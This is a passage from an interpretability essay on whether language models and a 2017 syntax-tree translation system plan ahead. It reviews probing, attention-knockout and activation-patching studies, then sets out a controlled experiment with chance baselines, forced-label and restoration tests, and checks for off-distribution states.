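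### Is the plan at the line break?

Steering at the last word of the first line leaves some doubt about whether the model had planned the second line's ending. The model might have no separate plan and simply retrieve the rhyme from that word whenever it is needed. Steering would then change the second line by changing the model's representation of the first. A line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from somewhere else. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect of steering at the line break only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

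*Where's the Plan?* examines this difference in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest model of each family, and much better than from the tokens after it. The researchers then patched the internal vectors at one position with vectors from a couplet that had a different rhyme. With every layer patched, the second line took on the other rhyme this often:

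| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied heavily on the line break. The other large models also held rhyme information there, but replacing it made almost no difference; they kept using the rhyme word itself. Someone with only the probe results would have concluded that several models use a plan at the line break, but they don't seem to.

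Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed information moving from the rhyme word to the line break. The rhyme word controlled the ending up to about layer 30. After that its influence dropped sharply, and the influence of the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%). These tests used five pairs of couplets with 20 samples each.

To find the heads that move the information, the researchers ranked heads by their attention weight from the line break to the rhyme word. The top three had weights of 0.95 to 0.99, but patching all three together did almost nothing. Patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. A stricter test, limited to the route from the rhyme word through these heads to the line break, changed it in 57%, about 90% of the peak effect. Patching control sets of heads never changed it. Attention weights were good for finding candidates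 here, but even a weight of 0.99 didn't mean a head could change the rhyme by itself.

The patching results show that the line break carries the rhyme's sound, but not that the model has already picked the final word. When a model was given a first line ending in "fright", with vectors from a line ending in "fear" inserted at the line break, its second line ended in "appear". It could have chosen "appear" at the line break or only when it reached the end of the second line. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence that a model plans specific words. *Where's the Plan?* also leaves open whether the model uses the line break the same way without patching.

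Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the rhyme word, the line break, or both. The model could no longer rhyme well when they blocked both, but it still planned well when they blocked only one. This suggests that the line break is useful in normal writing but the model can manage without it.

### Do larger models plan more?

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models plan ahead more. Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching increased with model size, and Maar and colleagues' measures of planning were generally higher in larger models. Maar and colleagues cite *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen (2026), as also finding weaker planning in small models. In the Gemma-3 family, the advantage of probing the line break rather than the token that follows it grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

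Size alone isn't enough, though. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but barely uses the line break. Gemma-3-12B barely uses it either, so the change within the Gemma family is abrupt. *Where's the Plan?* doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B differs from all the others.

The findings for small models seem to conflict, perhaps because the studies tested for different things. Maar and colleagues looked for a shift towards a rhyme family over many couplets, and report some planning in models with 1 billion parameters. Nainani and colleagues looked for a specific word in one couplet, the one about the carrot, which Gemma-2-2B completed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that passed both steps of their test, and the features favouring "habit" mattered only at the last token. A small model might favour words that rhyme without having already selected "habit".

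Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models trained to follow instructions than in the base versions. Nainani and colleagues labelled 24 programming tasks by whether the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B planned or improvised. The base version solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

The base version sometimes planned, but badly. In the tetrahedral task, its features favoured both the "2" it needed and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. Planning therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, and a poor translation from the 2017 system wouldn't show that its decoder hadn't planned.

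### From line breaks to brackets

Paragraph breaks, commas and line breaks can hold information about the text that follows, even though they have little meaning of their own. In Gemma-3-27B, the information at a line break also affects that text. It is therefore quite plausible that a decoder could use an opening bracket in the same way.

The architectures differ, however. In a Transformer, the internal vectors at the line break stay available to all later tokens, but in the 2017 system, anything the decoder reads at the first bracket has to be kept in a state that changes with every token.

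The couplets also show that a model can often take the easier option of going back to an earlier word. Thirteen of the 14 models in *Where's the Plan?* went back to the rhyme word instead of relying on the line break. The 2017 decoder can likewise go back to the German verb when it writes the English one, as it did in the headline about the Turkish police. If it behaves like most of these language models, whatever it stores about the verb at the first bracket may have little effect.

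### Inferring a plan from attention

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) base their conclusions about planning mainly on attention patterns, as the 2017 paper did. They studied Qwen3-4B while it solved school mathematics problems. They sorted its attention heads by how far back each one attends on average, then took one measure from the 30% of heads with the shortest reach and another from the 30% with the longest.

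From the short-range heads, they measured how far back each token attends:

look-back at *t* = Σₛ Aₜₛ × min(t − s, 10)

Aₜₛ is the average attention weight from token *t* to token *s*. A token's score is the sum of its weights, each multiplied by the distance to the token it attends to, with any distance over ten counted as ten. A token with 0.7 of its weight on the previous token and 0.3 on one forty tokens back would score 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7. A token's influence, measured from the long-range heads, is the average attention it receives from tokens 10 to 100 places later.

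Look-back tends to peak where a new phrase begins. Li and colleagues call the tokens at these peaks "preplan tokens" and the tokens with high influence "anchors". They suggest that the model attends to earlier text to introduce its next step, then writes an anchor that guides the reasoning after it. In 70 problems, 52.5% of the influence peaks came at or just after a look-back peak, compared with 36.9% when they shuffled the positions. The two kinds of peak are clearly related, but nearly half of the anchors don't fit the pattern.

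Timing is also a problem. By their definition, a token can attend to itself, so the model has already received a token when it computes that token's row of weights. Attention to distant earlier tokens can help the model choose the next token, but it can't have helped choose the token at the peak. Chen and colleagues found the same one-step difference when they aligned words in translation.

Li and colleagues then used the two measures in training. Reinforcement learning usually gives every token in an answer equal credit for a correct result. They gave selected tokens up to 1.5 times as much, and compared this with boosting tokens at random or tokens about which the model had been uncertain:

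| Tokens with extra credit | Number puzzles | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 48.0% |
| Random | 55.0% | 47.8% |
| Uncertain | 57.7% | 48.0% |
| Preplan | 59.9% | 50.0% |
| Anchor | 60.4% | 49.6% |
| Preplan and anchor combined | 63.1% | 50.1% |

The gains over random selection suggest that the attention measures pick out tokens worth reinforcing, which makes it less likely that the patterns are just noise. But a token can be important to an answer without the model having planned it, and extra credit for important tokens could improve training either way.

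Li and colleagues intervened on the text by replacing a token with another likely one and letting the model continue. After a change to a high-influence token, the new continuation had an average word overlap of 0.534 with the original, compared with 0.631 after a change to a low-influence token. They conclude that influence reflects something that "causally governs the model's planning and execution rhythm". The experiment shows that the words at those positions matter, as one would expect of intermediate results and definitions. It didn't alter the attention weights directly, so it can't show whether attention to a preplan token helps to produce the anchor that follows.

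## What experiment would show whether the first bracket's attention is planning?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment to test whether the 2017 observation shows planning. One possible design would first count how often the first opening bracket attends to a verb or a structural marker, and compare that with the rate we would expect without planning. It would then block the decoder's attention to the verb at that decoding step only, let it finish the sentence, and check what changes in the output.

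### Which systems to train

Aharoni and Goldberg trained their main tree system for two weeks on a single graphics card of the time, so training several new copies would be practical today. Five that differ only in their random starting point would be reasonable. Kondo and colleagues' recent tree-writing translator couldn't replace them, because it usually has to choose the verb's tag at its first step.

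Two plain-text systems would help with the comparison. One repeats the 2017 baseline but trains on exactly the same sentences as the tree systems. The other outputs the same meaningless token before the first English word of every translation. As with (ROOT, the token is fixed, so the decoder gets an extra step to attend to the source without having to choose an output. If it attends to the verb at this step too, the pattern doesn't depend on brackets, although it could still be planning.

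Each system's word links should also agree reasonably well with those of a statistical aligner, to rule out off-by-one attention.

The 2017 decoder used beam search, keeping the twelve best partial translations at every step. A tiny change in probability can then promote a different candidate, which makes the effect hard to trace. It would be simpler to have the decoder always write its most likely next token, then repeat the main tests with beam search.

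### Counting against chance

The experimenters should fix the target categories before looking at the attention weights. Otherwise a generous reader could count both "habe" and "unterbrechen" from the printed examples as main verbs. A parser can label each German token as the main clause's finite verb, its participle or infinitive, any other verb, a question mark, a hyphen or something else. "Habe" would then count as a hit and "unterbrechen" as a miss.

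Here is an invented example with 12 tokens:

Hat der Minister gestern in Berlin wirklich einen neuen Vertrag unterzeichnet ?

It means "Did the minister really sign a new contract in Berlin yesterday?" Three of the tokens are targets, namely "Hat", "unterzeichnet" and the question mark. A decoder that picked a token at random would hit one of them 3/12 = 25% of the time. If only "unterzeichnet" counted, the chance rate would fall to 1/12, or about 8%. For a whole test set of *N* sentences, the chance rate is the average over sentences:

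chance rate = (1/N) Σₛ kₛ/nₛ

where sentence *s* has nₛ tokens, of which kₛ are targets.

Suppose the chance rate is 25% in each of 100 sentences. Random choice would give 25 hits on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3, so 40 hits would be very unlikely to be luck. But a 40% hit rate, though well above chance, is far below what "consistently" suggests, which is perhaps 80% or 90%.

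Random choice is also a fairly weak baseline. German puts the finite verb in second position in an ordinary main clause, so a decoder that always attended to the second or third word would score well without detecting verbs. To control for this, an experimenter can take the position the bracket attended to in one sentence, apply it to another sentence of the same length, and count how often it lands on a verb. The bracket's actual hit rate has to exceed this rate as well as the random one.

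Repeating the count at other steps would answer three open questions. Counting (ROOT and (S separately would show which "first bracket" has the pattern. Comparing opening brackets before and after the English verb would show whether the attention stops once the verb is written. Counting at the first word of the plain-text baseline would show whether a decoder attends to the verb at its first step even when it isn't writing a bracket.

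Researchers should report the rates for each training run, because even thousands of sentences from one system reveal little about another. An average can also hide wide variation. In *Where's the Plan?*, the peak for Gemma-3-27B's line break averaged 63%, but the rates for individual pairs of couplets ranged from 40% to 90%. If four tree systems attended to verbs 90% of the time and a fifth did so 20% of the time, yet all five translated equally well, good translation evidently wouldn't need the pattern.

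### Knockout and patching

Two established methods can show whether the decoder uses the information it attends to. In attention knockout, an experimenter prevents one position from attending to another. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied this method to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They set the attention scores from the last position to the subject's tokens to minus infinity, which makes those weights zero after the softmax. Doing this across several neighbouring layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, depending on the layers.

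Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another run. It grew out of causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin also affects their health, so the drug has a direct effect on their health and an indirect one through the aspirin.

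Vig and colleagues gave a language model the prompt "The nurse said that" and divided its probability for "he" by its probability for "she". The ratio was 0.14 and rose to 13.1 when they changed "nurse" to "man". To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it has when the word is "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse".

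*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) compared three runs of a model. The first was an ordinary run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The second added random noise to the subject's vectors, which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". The third kept the noise but restored a single internal vector from the first run, then let the later computation continue without further changes. On average over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one vector in a middle layer recovered 8.7 of those points.

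Noise can be a poor choice, though. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with swapping in a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. In one factual recall test, the peak effect was two to five times as large with noise as with the swap. They suspect that noise breaks some of the model's mechanisms, and recommend the swap because it keeps the inputs normal.

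### Blocking the verb once

For the tree system, knockout means setting the verb's attention score to minus infinity at the first bracket only. The decoder then continues freely, whereas Moradi and colleagues restored the original weights before the next token in their one-step test.

Call the verb's original weight αᵥ, its source vector hᵥ, and the weighted average of all the other source vectors r. The context vector was αᵥhᵥ + (1 − αᵥ)r, and after the block it is simply r. So the block changes it by

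αᵥ (r − hᵥ)

Blocking a word with a higher weight causes a bigger change, whatever the word means, so for the main control the experimenters have to block a noun with the same weight as the verb. If the verb has more than half the weight, no noun can match it, but they could instead remove just part of the verb's weight. For example, if the verb has 0.6 and a noun has 0.2, they could compare taking 0.2 from the verb with taking 0.2 from the noun.

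If the first bracket is (ROOT, the decoder will almost certainly still write it when the attention is altered. Because the decoder is recurrent, any effect on the rest of the sentence then has to pass through one vector, the state s₁. If s₁ doesn't change, nothing later can change, and this attention can't be planning.

If it does move, the next label, the English verb and the word order are worth measuring. An outside aligner should identify the English verb and supply the links for the 2017 reordering score, because the block could also disturb the attention weights at later steps. The most useful sentences are those like the headline about the Turkish police, where the German verb comes last and the English verb has to come much earlier.

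A changed verb isn't enough to show planning, because the label could have changed first. If the decoder writes (FRAG instead of (S, the verb may disappear because fragments often have none. To rule this out, the experimenters can measure a direct effect, as Vig and colleagues did. They repeat the block but force the decoder to write the original label, then check whether the verb is still affected. A stricter version forces every original token up to the verb and compares the probability of "had" with and without the block. The text before the verb is then identical, so any difference must have come through the decoder's state.

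Another control blocks attention to the verb at a later bracket, such as the (NP that opens the subject. If this damages "had" as much as blocking it at the first bracket does, the first bracket has no special role.

### Swapping in another verb

Blocking removes information, while a swap can show which information the decoder uses. Take two sentences that differ only in the verb:

Jane hatte eine Katze. ("Jane had a cat.")

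Jane kaufte eine Katze. ("Jane bought a cat.")

The two German sentences need the same label and tree. The experimenters run the decoder on the first sentence but replace the first bracket's context vector with the one from the second sentence. If the decoder uses that vector to prepare the verb, "bought" should become more likely when the decoder reaches the verb, even though the German input still contains "hatte".

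*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models follow conditional rules, provides a suitable measure:

R = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_donor − LD_base)

In this example, LD would be the score for "bought" minus the score for "had", before the softmax. The base run uses the first sentence and the donor run uses the second. If LD were −6 in the base run, 5 in the donor run and −3.8 after the swap (invented values), R would be 2.2/11, or 0.2. The decoder would still write "had", so a test that recorded only the written word would miss that the swap had moved LD a fifth of the way towards the donor's value.

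The experimenters can also make a narrower swap, keeping all the first bracket's attention weights and replacing only the vector at the verb's position. No weight then moves to other words, which avoids one of the problems with blocking.

### What each explanation predicts

The alternatives to planning are label choice, an attention sink, and encoder vectors that mix the verb with its neighbours. The predictions are based on the simplest form of each explanation.

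| Test | Planning the verb | Label choice | Attention sink | Mixed encoder vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count hits at every bracket | High at the first bracket, lower after the English verb | High only where a verb or mark decides the label | Also high at other steps that need little from the source | No clear prediction |
| Block the verb at the first bracket | English verb less likely or misplaced | Next label changes, and the verb only with it | Little change, or damage everywhere | Words near the verb change as much as the verb |
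| Same block, original label forced | Effect on the verb remains | Effect disappears | Little change, or damage everywhere | Nearby words still change |
| Block an equally weighted noun | Verb hardly changes | Label seldom changes | Same result as blocking the verb | Often similar to blocking the verb |
| Block the verb at a later bracket | Smaller effect on the verb | Little change | Same result as at the first bracket | No clear prediction |
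| Swap in a context vector that differs only in the verb | Shift towards the other verb | No shift | No shift | Little shift |

Counting is the least useful test for separating the explanations, since planning and label choice both predict a high rate at the first bracket. The forced-label and swapped-verb tests are the most useful. If the decoder both chooses the label and prepares the verb at this step, the label would sometimes change, and its prediction of the verb would still get worse when the label was forced.

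### Why the block might show nothing

The decoder can also get the verb from its starting state, or by attending to "hatte" again when it writes "had". So it could store the verb at the first bracket, use it if needed, and still write a perfect translation after the block.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare this situation to an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough. Breaking either input alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Restoring one input after breaking both shows that it matters. They also report that backup components in language models usually replace only part of the lost effect, about 70% in one study. The tree system's backup could replace more, because attending to "hatte" a second time may supply everything the first time did.

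The experiment therefore needs a restoration test. The experimenters would run the decoder on "Jane kaufte eine Katze." and block "kaufte" at every step, but supply the first bracket's context vector from the sentence with "hatte". The starting state should come from a version with a third verb, so that it favours neither "kaufte" nor "hatte". If the decoder then tends to write "had", the context vector from the first bracket can carry a verb through to the right place. To show that the decoder relies on this route in ordinary translation, the single block must still have some effect.

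### States the decoder never met in training

All these interventions can put the network in states that never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all of a network's normal states lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Some of these abnormal states are harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but others can activate parts of the network that normal inputs never use.

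A blocked context vector is still an average of real source vectors, so it is probably less strange than a vector of zeros. But checking that a vector looks normal isn't a reliable safeguard. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions had worked only because of a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, two common measures of distance from normal states did worse than chance (0.5) at identifying those interventions, with scores of 0.21 to 0.46.

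Keeping the later units within their normal ranges and seeing whether the effect survived worked better, though it was less reliable when the hidden pathway itself stayed within those ranges. The same check can be run on the tree decoder's states and gates. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on single units leaving their normal range, so the problem may be rare, but in one test on Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30%.

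Another remedy is to include the intervention in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that removing an input is a valid test only if the model has learned to handle missing inputs. They train their model with randomly masked tokens. A tree system could likewise be trained with random source positions blocked at random steps. But this might change the behaviour under study by teaching the decoder to keep extra copies of the verb or to rely less on any single reading. It would be best to test systems trained with and without blocking, and to trust a result more if it appears in both.

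### Telling a specific effect from damage

Changing attention can make a translation worse overall. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, replacing a model's cross-attention weights with patterns from elsewhere often sharply reduced translation quality. If blocking attention to the verb at the first bracket produced garbled English, the verb's translation would get worse along with everything else, which would not be evidence of planning.

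*Test, then Route* guards against this by counting a changed answer only if the two possible answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. The tree system needs a rule like the one Nainani and colleagues apply to nonsense. Experimenters should discard translations with malformed trees or very improbable words, and report how many they discarded. If they had to discard most of the translations, the intervention would be too crude.

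*Where's the Plan?* also used two controls at the rhyme word. One replaced the internal vector with zeros, and the other replaced it with a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced the intended rhyme more than occasionally, whereas the proper swap's success rate reached 90% in one model and 96% in another. In the tree system, swapping in a context vector from an unrelated sentence should disturb the translation without making "bought" more likely.

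For a convincing positive result, with the label forced, blocking the verb would have to make "had" less likely while barely changing the probabilities of "Jane" and "cat", and blocking an equally weighted noun would have to not do the same. Swapping in the other vector would have to favour "bought" specifically, not verbs in general. These effects would also have to appear in most of the training runs.

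If none of this happened, even in the restoration test, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the first bracket's attention helps plan the verb. The decoder could still be planning by other means, such as preparing the verb from its starting state or at a later bracket, because changing the first bracket's attention would not prevent either.
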